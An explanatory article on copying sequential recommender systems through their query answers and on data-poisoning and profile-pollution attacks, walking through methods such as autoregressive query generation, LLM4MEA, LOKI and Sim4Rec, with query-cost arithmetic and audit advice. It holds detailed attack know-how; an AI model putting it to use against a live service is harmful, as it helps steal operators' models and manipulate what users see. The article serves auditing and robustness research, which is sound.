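# Copying a recommender through its queries, and testing its robustness to changed interaction data

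## Recommenders, interaction data and the ways they can be attacked

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as that of a shop, streaming service or news site. Most recommenders learn from what people clicked, viewed, played or bought. An outsider who can only send item histories to the system and see the lists it returns may be able to train a working imitation, then use it to design attacks on the original. Even without an attacker, a few wrong or missing records in the training data may change the recommendations given to people who had nothing to do with those records.

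### From a log to a ranked list

Interaction data starts as a log in which each row records a user, an item and usually a time. If a customer of an outdoor shop buys a tent, a sleeping bag, a stove, a lantern, boots and a rucksack, in that order, the log gains six rows, scattered among those of other customers. To turn the log into training data, researchers group the rows by user and sort each group by time. *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) and *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) both count any rating or review as one positive event, even if the customer hated the item. Both papers drop users with fewer than five events. They hold out the last item in each history for the final test and the one before it for tuning, so the model trains on this customer's tent, sleeping bag, stove and lantern, while the boots are used for tuning and the rucksack for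 the test.

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the ordered list of earlier ones. It is usually trained autoregressively, which means it learns to predict each item after the first from only the items before it. If a history contains a tent, a sleeping bag, a stove and a lantern, the model learns to predict the sleeping bag from the tent, the stove from the tent and sleeping bag, and the lantern from the first three items. Kang and McAuley describe this as pairing the sequence with a copy of itself shifted by one place, so a history of four items yields three training examples at once.

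To recommend, the model condenses the history into a list of numbers, a vector. Every item in the catalogue has a vector too, and in Kang and McAuley's model the item's score is the inner product of the two: multiply the matching entries and add up. Real vectors have dozens of entries or more. With two, and with invented values, suppose the camper's first five purchases come out as (0.8, 0.6):

| Item | Item vector | Score | Rank |
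|---|---|---|---|
| Head torch | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.40 | 1 |
| Water filter | (1.0, 0.7) | 1.22 | 2 |
| Rucksack | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.10 | 3 |
| Map | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 4 |
| Paperback | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.20 | 5 |

The shop then shows the k highest-ranked items, called the top-k list. With k = 3, the camper sees the head torch, water filter and rucksack, in that order and without their scores. An outsider also sees at most this ordered list.

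### Two measures of a good list

Recall@K is the share of the items a user went on to choose that appear in the top K recommendations. With one held-out item per user, it is either 1 or 0 for each user, and its average is the proportion of users whose held-out item appears in the top K. The camper's rucksack ranked third, so Recall@1 is 0, while Recall@3 and Recall@5 are 1.

NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit to hits nearer the top of the list. A hit at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), and dividing the total by the best possible total puts the result between 0 and 1. With one held-out item the best total is 1, so the rucksack at rank 3 gives an NDCG@5 of 1/log₂(4) = 0.5. It would have scored 1 at rank 1, about 0.63 at rank 2, and 0 outside the top K. Both measures compare a list with what the user did. To check whether an imitation returns the same list as the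 original, researchers use a different measure, Agreement@K.

Published values need some care, because the papers usually don't rank the whole catalogue. Kang and McAuley rank each held-out item against 100 others, drawn at random from those the user never touched. Sun and colleagues also use 100 but draw popular items more often, which makes it harder for the held-out item to rank highly. Both tested on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings by 6,040 users. An unpersonalised list of the most popular films reaches a Recall@10 of 0.43 in the first paper and 0.14 in the second, where shuffling the 101 candidates at random would give about 0.10. The difference comes mainly from the choice of candidates, since the popularity list hardly changed between the papers. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), who ran the main experiments on copying recommenders in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential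 Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, draw their 100 uniformly. Their SASRec model's score of 0.817 on MovieLens-1M is therefore the rate at which the right film was in the first ten of 101 candidates, which is much easier than reaching the first ten of all 3,416 films in the data.

### Four models that recur

Most of the experiments on copying and robustness use a handful of published models from 2017 to 2020.

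*Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) introduced NARM, a model built around a recurrent network, which reads a history one item at a time and updates a running summary after each. An attention component weights the earlier items to form a second summary, in which items central to the visit count for more. NARM joins the two summaries, then scores the items in the catalogue.

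**SASRec**, Kang and McAuley's model, replaces recurrence with a transformer, a network in which each position in the sequence draws directly on other positions through attention weights. Kang and McAuley blocked every link from a position to a later one, so the model cannot use an item to predict that same item. It processes all positions in parallel, and they found it more than ten times faster to train than recurrent and convolutional models.

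**BERT4Rec.** Sun and colleagues remove that block, so each position draws on the items both before and after it. Training the model to predict the next item would then be trivial, because that item is already in the input. Instead, they replace random items with blanks and train the model to fill them in. Given tent, blank, stove, lantern, for example, it should recover the sleeping bag. To get a recommendation, they put a blank at the end of the history.

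*LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) ignores order and treats the log as a graph that links users to items. Each round of computation replaces a user's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the user's items, and an item's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the item's users. The final vectors are averages over all rounds, and a score is again an inner product. The weight of a link is 1/√(number of the user's items × number of the item's users), so for a customer with four items, a tent that 25 people bought gets a weight of 1/10 and a lantern that 2,500 people bought gets 1/100.

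The ranking of the two transformers is less settled than the original papers suggest. Sun and colleagues report a Recall@10 on MovieLens-1M of 0.697 for BERT4Rec and 0.663 for SASRec. Enough later comparisons disagreed that *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) set out to test whether BERT4Rec was systematically better. Klenitskiy and Vasilev offer one explanation in *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss* (2023). SASRec's original training compares the right item with a single random wrong one, whereas BERT4Rec's compares it with the whole catalogue. When they trained both models with the whole-catalogue comparison, SASRec was clearly better and faster. In the copying experiments, then, "SASRec" names an architecture but not a training method, and two recommenders with that label can return quite different lists.

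### Attacks at use and attacks in training

Yue and colleagues sort attacks on recommenders by the stage at which the false data arrives.

In profile pollution, an attacker adds items to one user's history without changing the model. If the attacker adds a drone and a camera after the camper's boots, the model returns a different list because its input has changed. Other users' lists stay the same, and removing the two items restores the original list.

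In data poisoning, an attacker adds fake users or interactions to the training data. This has no effect until the operator retrains the model. After that, it can affect every user, and deleting the fake rows does not help until the operator retrains again.

Researchers disagree on how realistic the first kind is. Yue and colleagues assume that the attacker can write into a real user's history, and leave how the attacker would do so outside the scope of their research. In their survey *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) hold that attack scenarios generally limit tampering with a user's past behaviour, and name fake users and falsified item descriptions as the two main routes. They cover only changes in training data, partly because many recommenders cannot serve a new user until someone updates the model. LightGCN, for example, learns a vector for each user it trained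 on and has none for a new user. A sequential recommender, by contrast, will process any history it receives. That makes pollution possible, and also copying by query, since the copyist sends histories that no real customer produced.

Attacks also differ in their goal, and either goal can be pursued at either stage. A targeted attack promotes or demotes a particular item, such as one brand of head torch, and its success is measured by where that item ranks. An untargeted attack tries to make recommendations worse or less stable in general. Yue and colleagues' experiments are all targeted promotion, at both stages, so they provide little evidence about how easily an untargeted attack could disturb a recommender.

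### Errors that nobody intended

Suppose the camper buys a friend a paperback between buying the stove and the lantern. The log now includes a purchase that doesn't reflect the camper's own taste. Zhang and colleagues call this natural noise and give accidental clicks and gifts as the typical cases. Designers have long considered this problem too. Li and colleagues justified NARM's attention component with the example of a shopper who clicks on suit trousers by mistake while comparing shirts.

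A row of interaction data records a user, an item and a time, but not the reason for the interaction. If a customer buys a paperback as a gift and an attacker fakes the same purchase, the two rows are identical and have the same effect on a model trained on them. But accidental changes to the data fall more or less anywhere, while an attacker can search for the row that does the most harm. It therefore makes sense to test a recommender with both random changes and the worst changes anyone can find, and to expect different results.

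The survey's formal definition of robustness covers both cases, since it does not mention an attacker. Write P(D) for the test performance of a model trained on data D, and Δ for a change to that data. The recommender is robust if

|P(D) − P(D + Δ)| ≤ δ for every Δ no larger than ε,

where the operator chooses ε, the size of change to withstand, and δ, the drop in performance to put up with. "Every" makes this a worst-case standard, and no finite number of random trials can establish it.

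The definition misses cases where average performance holds steady while individual lists change almost completely. Suppose the shop retrains after a small change in its log, and the camper's new top five is socks, gas canister, rucksack, compass, towel. The rucksack is still third, so Recall@5 is still 1 and NDCG@5 is still 0.5, yet the other four recommendations are new. Detecting this requires comparing the lists themselves before and after the change, as Rank List Sensitivity does.

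### Copying models before recommenders

Researchers studied how to learn about a model from its answers before they applied the idea to recommenders. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work on attacking classifiers had assumed the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. They studied how an attacker could instead learn just enough to construct attacks by probing the classifier. They gave efficient methods for linear classifiers and tried them on spam filtering.

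Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, went after the model itself, and set out what the literature now calls model extraction: training a copy from a model's answers to queries. Their simplest case is almost school algebra. A logistic regression on d input features computes a probability p from d weights w and a constant β, with

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

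Each query x that returns an exact p gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries will very likely determine the model. On Amazon's machine-learning service, the researchers copied a digit classifier they had trained in their own accounts, using 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every tested input. Two decision trees hosted by the company BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

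These attacks depended on precise confidence values. When the researchers used only the predicted class, they could still match many kinds of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A recommender that returns a ranked list without scores lies between the two cases, because the order of 100 items carries far more information than one class label but gives no equations to solve.

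Tramèr and colleagues could choose their queries at random because their inputs were short lists of features. Images are harder because random pixels don't resemble the inputs the victim was built for, so early attackers relied on photographs similar to the training data. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) needs no such photographs. It trains a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagree as much as possible. The copy then trains to match the victim on those images, and the two steps alternate until the query budget runs out. Improving the generator requires knowing how the victim's output responds to small changes in the image, which an outsider cannot compute. The algorithm estimates this by shifting the image slightly in a few random directions, querying the victim again, and measuring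 how much the predictions change.

Yue and colleagues point out that methods of this kind do not transfer directly to recommenders, because their inputs are discrete. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but the camper's stove can only be swapped for another item, and items with neighbouring catalogue numbers may have nothing in common. Ranked output adds a second difficulty. A slight change in a probability is visible, but a ranked list stays the same until two items trade places, so an attacker often learns nothing from a small change to the input.

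Later image methods have loosened some of these requirements. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes work that avoids estimating the victim's gradients, and one method, DFMS-HL, that needs only the predicted label. According to the same paper, DFMS-HL is not strictly data-free, because it starts from a synthetic set of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. An attacker copying a shop's recommender has no obvious equivalent of that set. Shapes and photographs resemble other images, and an attacker copying a text model can use sentences from Wikipedia, but an item number from one catalogue means nothing in another. Without the victim's data, the attacker's best evidence of which items belong together is the lists that the victim returns.

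## Fixing what the attacker knows, can ask and wants

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Anyone auditing their own recommender needs one before the first query, because they can look up information that an outsider lacks, such as the weights, the log and the best-selling items. Some of that information can easily leak into the test, and a surrogate that benefits from the leak will look more dangerous than any an outsider could build.

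### Writing down the assumptions

In every attack discussed here, the attacker cannot see the victim's weights, but assumptions about training data vary. Yue and colleagues give the attacker no training data and no item statistics such as popularity. This is stricter than necessary for some real shops. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, point out that Amazon and Newegg list popular products on their homepages. A full dataset is much harder to get. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) says that crawling a platform to collect one is extremely slow and doesn't guarantee good data.

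When an attack is said to need no data, each step is worth checking. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that their attacker lacks the victim's training data, and the copying step uses none. But they choose items to add to a user's history using a table of which items occur together, built from "historical logs". An auditor who filled that table from the shop's own log would be testing a better-informed attacker than the one in the threat model.

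Yue and colleagues don't list access to the item catalogue among their assumptions, but their attacker must know the ID of every item, because each generated history starts with a random one. The attacker also needs a suitable history length. Yue and colleagues generate histories of 200 items for MovieLens-1M and 50 for their other two datasets, Steam (video games) and Amazon Beauty. These are also the longest histories their victim models accept. The attacker needs item titles as well if the attack asks a language model to choose like a shopper, but not if it picks items by ID.

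Yue and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's general type of architecture, for example that it is a transformer, but they also test wrong guesses. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) found that copying worked best when the surrogate and victim shared an architecture. An auditor who reuses the shop's model code for the surrogate therefore gives the attacker an advantage.

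The threat model should also fix the length of the returned list, the query limit and the unit for counting queries. It should state the attacker's goal too, because that determines what to measure. An attacker who wants to run a rival service needs a copy that recommends well, while one who wants to promote a head torch needs a copy that behaves as the victim does when the head torch is involved. Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, mention that a copy can also be used to find out whether a particular user's history was in the training data.

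Copying a recommender requires only answers to queries. Profile pollution also requires read and write access to a user's history, and data poisoning requires a way to change the training data. Listing these kinds of access separately in the threat model helps readers avoid mistaking a successful copy for a successful pollution or poisoning attack.

Operators often won't know which assumptions hold. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) addressed this in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* by defining attackers with high, medium and low knowledge. An audit can also vary the attacker's knowledge, for instance by running the test once with the right architecture and once with a wrong one.

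### Five attackers compared

Three of the attackers in the table below copy the victim through queries. The other two, LOKI and PoisonRec, are older and use data poisoning. LOKI comes from *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), and PoisonRec from *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020).

| | Yue and colleagues | Zhang and Liu | Zhao and colleagues (LLM4MEA) | Zhang and colleagues (LOKI) | Song and colleagues (PoisonRec) |
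|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | 10% or less, used only to guide query generation | None; a second setting adds short histories from a few users | Every user's full history | Very limited knowledge |
| Item information | Item numbers | Item numbers and metadata | Item numbers, titles and categories | Item numbers | Item numbers |
| Architecture | Known in the main tests | Known in the main tests | Known in the main tests | Unknown | Unknown |
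| What comes back | Top 100 | Top 100 | Top 100, in response to clicks | A few readings, such as how often the target appears | A reward after each injection of fake behaviour |
| Limit | 5,000 sequences | 5,000 sequences | 5,000 sequences | Few fake users, few readings | Repeated rounds of injection |
| Goal | Copy the model, then promote an item | Copy the model | Copy the model | Promote chosen items | Steer recommendations |

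LOKI is designed for an attacker who has the data but can hardly test anything. The attacker doesn't know when the operator will retrain, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single retraining takes anywhere from a few hours to days. They also say that providers generally restrict how often anyone can get feedback. Trial and error on the real system would therefore take too long, so the attacker builds a stand-in by training several recommenders on the full log and combining their rankings by a weighted vote. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, then tries out sequences of fake behaviour on this stand-in.

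Retraining even the stand-in after every attempt would be slow, so LOKI estimates the result instead. If a model with parameters θ was trained on N examples, adding one more example z changes the parameters by roughly

Δθ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of the target item's score gives the expected change in that score, and the agent's reward is a weighted average of these changes over the target users and items. Success is measured by the display rate, the share of target users whose top-k list includes the target items. If 1,000 buyers of boots are the targets and the head torch appears in 120 of their lists, the display rate is 12%.

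Yue and colleagues object that LOKI needs the complete log, which outsiders rarely have, especially when it consists of clicks and views that are never published. They also consider the computation with H impractical for recurrent and transformer models, even with the usual shortcuts.

PoisonRec doesn't use the log and instead learns directly from the victim. Its agent injects fake behaviour, observes a reward and adjusts its next attempt. Song and colleagues tested it on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets and report good results with limited knowledge. However, Zhang and colleagues considered this kind of trial and error too slow for a live system. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, also lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks.

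An attacker who copies a recommender by querying it needs neither the log nor repeated injections, but does need a large number of answers.

### What 5,000 queries cost

Yue and colleagues count each whole sequence as one unit of the query budget. A service that answers one history at a time would count differently. To grow a history, the attacker sends one item, picks a second from the list that comes back, sends both, picks a third, and so on. A history of T items therefore takes T − 1 calls. Applied to the paper's settings, the arithmetic is:

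| Dataset | Items per sequence | Calls per sequence | Calls for 5,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 200 | 199 | 995,000 |
| Steam, Beauty | 50 | 49 | 245,000 |

These totals are calculations and don't appear in the paper. Asking for one more list after the last item would add 5,000 calls to each total.

Random histories do not save queries. The attacker could choose all 200 items in advance, but Yue and colleagues still record the victim's list after every item because they train the surrogate on each list. Zhang and Liu also count one synthetic sequence as one query, although their training formula sums the error over every position in every sequence and so needs a list for each position.

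At one call per second, 995,000 calls take eleven and a half days and 245,000 take nearly three. The attacker can build different histories in parallel, but has to make the calls within each history one after another. If the operator retrains the recommender during that time, the surrogate's training data will mix outputs from two versions of the victim model.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the number of calls by letting their language model, which plays the shopper, pick five items from each list instead of one. For a history of 50 items, that means 10 calls instead of 49, or 50,000 for 5,000 sequences. The attacker then has no lists for the positions in between, unless they make those calls too. In one test on the Beauty data, picking five at a time cut the cost of the language model from about $38 to $7.69. Neither figure includes anything the victim might charge.

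Counting queries as sequences or as calls can reverse a comparison between attacks. Zeng and colleagues estimate that LOKI needs m·n data points, for m users and n items, and that model extraction needs c·k, for c queries that each return k items. For MovieLens-1M, m·n is 20.6 million. With k at 100, extraction needs only 500,000 list entries if c is 5,000 sequences, but 99.5 million if c is 995,000 calls, nearly five times LOKI's figure. On Steam, which has 334,542 users, extraction needs far less than LOKI by either count. An audit report should give the number of both sequences and calls.

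### How real services differ

The experiments assume a service that accepts any history and returns the 100 best items from a single model. This assumption can be checked against the public request format of Amazon Personalize, a service companies use to build recommenders on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS.

According to AWS's *get-recommendations* reference, a request to Personalize for personal recommendations must contain a user ID, and the service ignores any item ID. The caller therefore can't submit an arbitrary history. Before anyone can get the list for tent, sleeping bag, stove, those events must be recorded under a user. The caller is also normally the shop's own software, and a visitor sees only what the shop chooses to display.

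Zhao and colleagues' clicks-only attacker is closer to this situation, but their experiments leave out a side effect of clicking. Shops record clicks, so the attacker's queries would enter the training data and change the model at the next retraining. Five thousand histories of 50 items would add 250,000 events to the log, compared with 353,962 in the whole Beauty dataset. An auditor can avoid this by querying a frozen copy with logging switched off, but should then state in the threat model that queries do not enter the training data.

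A list of 100 is possible but unusual for Personalize. AWS sets the default at 25 items and the maximum at 500, or 50 if the caller also wants item descriptions. Zhao and colleagues note that users don't typically browse lists as long as the ones in their tests, and shorter lists make copying harder. In another respect, the papers underestimate what an attacker gets. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) describes deployed systems as typically returning only a top-k ranking, but the response format in AWS's *API RS GetRecommendations* has a field for each item's score. Anyone who obtained those scores would learn how far apart two neighbouring items are, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

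The list may also come from more than one model. Personalize lets the operator add promotions, which apply extra business rules to a chosen share of the list. Suppose the outdoor shop reserves 5 of its 25 places for a sale on tents. A surrogate trained on these lists will learn to recommend tents to everyone, and will be wrong when the sale ends. The operator therefore has to decide whether to protect the model or the complete list that customers see. This choice doesn't arise in the papers, where each victim is a single model. An outsider can query only the complete list, so a realistic audit should do the same. Repeating the audit on the model alone then shows how much the other stages hinder the attacker.

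No study up to 2026 appears to have copied a live or production recommender in this way. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack still uses victim models trained on MovieLens-1M, Steam and Beauty, the three public datasets that Yue and colleagues used in 2021. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which false activity manipulated the recommenders of Amazon, YouTube and Yelp, but those experiments tested whether outsiders could influence a live system, not copy it.

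Offline tests also leave out the effect of recommendations on later behaviour. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) acknowledges that offline experiments cannot directly simulate which items people see online, and uses a popularity-based rule instead. The operator of a live service has records of what it showed each user, so an internal audit could test this effect better than any of the published experiments.

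## Generating query sequences without any training data

An attacker without the victim's log has to invent the histories to send. The recommender will return recommendations for any sequence of item IDs, but there are too many sequences to try them all. The 3,416 films in MovieLens-1M make almost 40 billion possible three-item histories. The methods below differ in how they choose the few thousand to send.

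### Random and autoregressive histories

Suppose the outdoor shop sells only eight items and its recommender returns the top three. To keep the example small, this recommender looks only at the last item in a history, whereas real ones use all of it. These are its lists:

| Last item | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Sleeping bag | Stove | Boots |
| Sleeping bag | Tent | Stove | Boots |
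| Stove | Gas canister | Tent | Sleeping bag |
| Gas canister | Stove | Tent | Sleeping bag |
| Boots | Socks | Tent | Stove |
| Socks | Boots | Tent | Sleeping bag |
| Map | Boots | Socks | Tent |
| Paperback | Tent | Stove | Sleeping bag |

The simplest method draws each item from the catalogue with equal probability, regardless of the items before it. Yue and colleagues use this as their baseline. Their own method, autoregressive generation, draws only the first item this way and picks each later one from the victim model's latest list of recommendations.

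Here are both methods, starting from the same item:

| Step | Random item | List returned | Autoregressive item | List returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paperback | Tent, stove, sleeping bag | Paperback | Tent, stove, sleeping bag |
| 2 | Socks | Boots, tent, sleeping bag | Stove | Gas canister, tent, sleeping bag |
| 3 | Map | Boots, socks, tent | Gas canister | Stove, tent, sleeping bag |
| 4 | Gas canister | Stove, tent, sleeping bag | Tent | Sleeping bag, stove, boots |

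After the paperback, the autoregressive customer buys a stove, fuel and a tent, as if preparing for a camping trip. The random customer's purchases have no such pattern, but the lists in the random column are still genuine. After the socks, the victim recommends boots, a tent and a sleeping bag, as it would for a real customer who had just bought socks. Yue and colleagues say that surrogates trained on random histories still recommend well because the lists correctly show what follows the latest click.

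An attacker who always picked the top item in this example would start with the paperback and then alternate between tent and sleeping bag forever, so Yue and colleagues sample from the list instead. They found that favouring the higher ranks worked about as well as picking uniformly from all 100 items. The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues still uses this method, starting from a random item and sampling each later one from the victim's list.

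### Why the histories resemble the log, and where they don't

A sequential recommender learns which items tend to follow which histories. The probability of a whole history is a product of such predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

If the attacker could sample each item from the victim's own probabilities, the sequences would follow the distribution of customer histories the victim has learned, just as a language model generates text one word at a time. The attack only approximates this, because the first item is chosen uniformly at random, the victim's list gives ranks instead of probabilities, and recommendations ranked below 100 can't be picked. A list of 100 covers about 3% of the films in MovieLens-1M but only 0.2% of the products in Beauty.

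Yue and colleagues plotted the generated data against the training data and concluded that autoregressive histories resembled it much more closely than random ones. They point out that an attacker could also imitate the training data by drawing items according to their popularity, but this would need statistics their attacker doesn't have and would miss the order in which people buy things.

The cut-off at rank 100 causes what Zhao and colleagues call exposure bias. The attacker can pick only items that the victim shows, so the generated data contains too many of the victim's favourites and too few of everything else. In the toy shop, the tent is on seven of the eight lists, while the map and the paperback are on none. If the attacker keeps picking uniformly from the lists, the long-run shares of the items work out as follows:

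| Item | Random | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 12.5% | 25% |
| Stove | 12.5% | 24% |
| Sleeping bag | 12.5% | 21% |
| Boots | 12.5% | 17% |
| Gas canister | 12.5% | 8% |
| Socks | 12.5% | 6% |
| Map | 12.5% | 0% |
| Paperback | 12.5% | 0% |

The map can appear in an autoregressive history only as the first item. The attacker therefore learns very little about what the shop recommends to people who buy maps, although the shop may have many such customers.

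Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on a NARM victim trained on Beauty by counting how many of the items recommended in each round of querying had never come up before. With autoregressive generation, the count had dropped almost to zero after 50 rounds. Further queries still produced new combinations of familiar items.

Later work has mostly kept the autoregressive loop and tried to improve the choice of item. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* names graph neural networks and large language models as the tools attackers now combine with this loop. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use graph neural networks in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, and Zhao and colleagues use large language models.

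### A language model as the shopper

In LLM4MEA, Zhao and colleagues use a language model to choose each item instead of picking it at random. The prompt tells the model to act as a user with certain preferences, and lists the titles of the items it has already viewed and those the victim now recommends. The model replies with the title it chooses. A program adds that item to the history, queries the victim again and puts the new list in the next prompt.

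Long histories make the prompts expensive, and language models use very long inputs poorly. A step called memory compression therefore shortens the history in the prompt by keeping equal numbers of items from the beginning and the end and dropping the middle. With room for four items, the history tent, sleeping bag, stove, lantern, boots, rucksack becomes tent, sleeping bag, boots, rucksack, though the victim still receives all six items. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people remember the start and end of a list best.

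A second step, preference stabilisation, is meant to stop the imaginary shopper's taste from drifting. Once the history reaches a set length, the language model receives it with a description of the platform and writes a summary of what this user likes, which is included in every later prompt. The early items therefore have a lasting influence, and they consist of a random first item and whatever the victim recommended after it. As a result, this step can't make the mix of shoppers match the shop's real customers, even if it makes each shopper consistent.

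Language models also tend to choose items near the top of a list regardless of what they are, which is known as position bias. When Zhao and colleagues gave their model lists of 100 unrelated Beauty products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions, where an even spread would give 30%. They therefore shuffle each list before giving it to the model, but use the original order to train the surrogate. The model still favours the top positions after shuffling, but these now hold arbitrary items from the list, so some of its choices are probably still close to random.

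None of this helps with exposure bias, because the model can choose only from what the victim shows. So Zhao and colleagues add some histories made entirely of uniform random items, enough to bring in about 90% of the catalogue. The number comes from a standard result known as the coupon collector's problem. If u of n items are still unseen, the next random draw finds a new one with probability u/n, which takes n/u draws on average. Adding up these waits until m different items have appeared gives

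E[K] = n · (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−m+1)).

In the toy shop, it takes 13.7 draws on average to see seven of the eight items and 21.7 to see all eight, so the last item alone takes eight draws. It therefore makes sense to stop at 90% coverage, which takes about 2.3 draws per item in the catalogue according to the formula. Full coverage of Beauty would take some 626,000 draws, two and a half times the 250,000 in 5,000 histories of 50 items each.

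Applied to the three datasets in the LLM4MEA experiments (Games is a set of Amazon reviews of video games), the formula gives these amounts:

| Dataset | Items | Random draws for 90% | Histories of 50 items | Share of 5,000 histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 54,542 | 125,600 | 2,510 | 50% |
| Games | 23,464 | 54,000 | 1,080 | 22% |
| Steam | 13,046 | 30,000 | 600 | 12% |

The draws and shares are calculations, not published figures. The last column assumes that the random histories count towards the 5,000 that Zhao and colleagues say they used in every experiment. If so, half of the Beauty data was generated without the language model.

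The random histories also seem to account for most of the improvement. Agreement@10 is the share of the victim's top ten items that the surrogate also puts in its top ten. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset in the published results, it was 0.565 for plain autoregressive data, 0.595 when the language model picked the items, and 0.697 with the random histories added. Zhao and colleagues didn't test random picks from the victim's lists combined with the random histories, so it isn't clear how much of the final result depends on having a language model.

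The language model is at least cheap to use. The run on Beauty, in which it picked five items from each list returned by a NARM victim, cost $7.69 and took under two hours. It used 102 million tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. The model was the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old.

The published tests give little reason to expect a large gain from a newer model, although it might choose more like a person. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Beauty test with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Agreement@10 ranged only from 0.603 to 0.639 across these three and GPT-4o-mini, which scored highest. Uniform random histories alone had reached 0.626, higher than two of the four models. Beauty is therefore a poor dataset for testing whether more human-like choices help, and repeating the test on Games or Steam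 would be more informative.

### Measuring realism

To test whether generated histories are realistic, Zhao and colleagues count how often each item occurs in them and how often each pair of items occurs side by side, then compare the counts with those from the real log. They call single items unigrams and adjacent pairs bigrams. The measure, N-gram divergence, is

D = Σ P(g) · log(P(g) / Q(g)),

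where the sum runs over all items or pairs g, P(g) is the share of g in the real data and Q(g) its share in the generated data. Identical data gives 0, and larger values mean a worse match. Since the formula breaks down if Q(g) is zero, a small constant takes the place of any zero. An attacker can't calculate D without the log, but an auditor can.

Suppose the toy shop's real sales are 20% tents, 15% each of sleeping bags, stoves and boots, 10% each of gas canisters, socks and maps, and 5% paperbacks. With natural logarithms, the unigram divergence is 0.06 for the random data and 0.56 for the autoregressive data, using the long-run shares above and replacing the zeros with 0.001. The autoregressive data contains sensible purchases in a sensible order, yet it scores about nine times worse, almost entirely because maps and paperbacks are missing. Replacing the zeros with 0.0001 instead raises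 its score to 0.90. The measure penalises missing items severely and invented behaviour only lightly, and its value depends on the constant chosen to replace the zeros.

This helps to explain the published results. Averaged over datasets and victims, LLM4MEA's divergence was lower than that of the other two methods by these amounts:

| Compared with | Single items | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
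| Autoregressive data | 64.98% | 4.74% |
| Random data | 10.67% | 16.27% |

LLM4MEA reproduces the frequency of individual items far better than autoregressive generation, but only slightly better than random draws. Its added random histories would produce this pattern even if the language model contributed nothing. The averages also suggest that plain autoregressive data matched the real log worse than random data on single items, and somewhat better on pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that autoregressive data is much more realistic than random data. On Steam, however, random data was the least realistic of all for every victim model. Steam has the smallest catalogue of the three datasets and more than ten times as many recorded interactions as either of the others.

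The pair results need more caution. Beauty has nearly three billion possible ordered pairs of items, but 5,000 histories of 50 items contain only 245,000 consecutive pairs. Most pairs in the real log will be missing from any generated data of this size, so the constant that replaces zeros probably dominates the score. A 5% difference between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one has captured shopping habits better.

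### Searching for histories where the copy fails

In *Sim4Rec*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) start from two faults they found in autoregressive data. It was heavily biased towards popular items, and it was repetitive, with some histories containing little more than one repeated item.

The first part of the method, controllable sequence generation, keeps the autoregressive loop but changes the probability of picking each item. An item that has occurred f times in the histories generated so far gets a weight of 1/(f + 1) if f is 0, 1 or 2, and a different formula sets the weight if f is 3 or more. The program halves an item's weight if the item is already in the current history.

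In the toy shop, suppose the only history so far is paperback, stove, gas canister, tent. The victim now returns sleeping bag, stove, boots. The sleeping bag and boots are unused, so each has weight 1. The stove has occurred once, which reduces its weight to 1/2, and it is in this history, which halves the weight again to 1/4. The probabilities are 44% for the sleeping bag, 11% for the stove and 44% for the boots, instead of a third each. The weights apply only to items on the list, so the map still cannot be chosen.

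In Sim4Rec, Wang and colleagues use these histories to train a generator, a small recurrent network that learns to produce similar histories by itself. The generator assigns a probability to every item in the catalogue, so it can in principle produce a map where the victim's lists never would.

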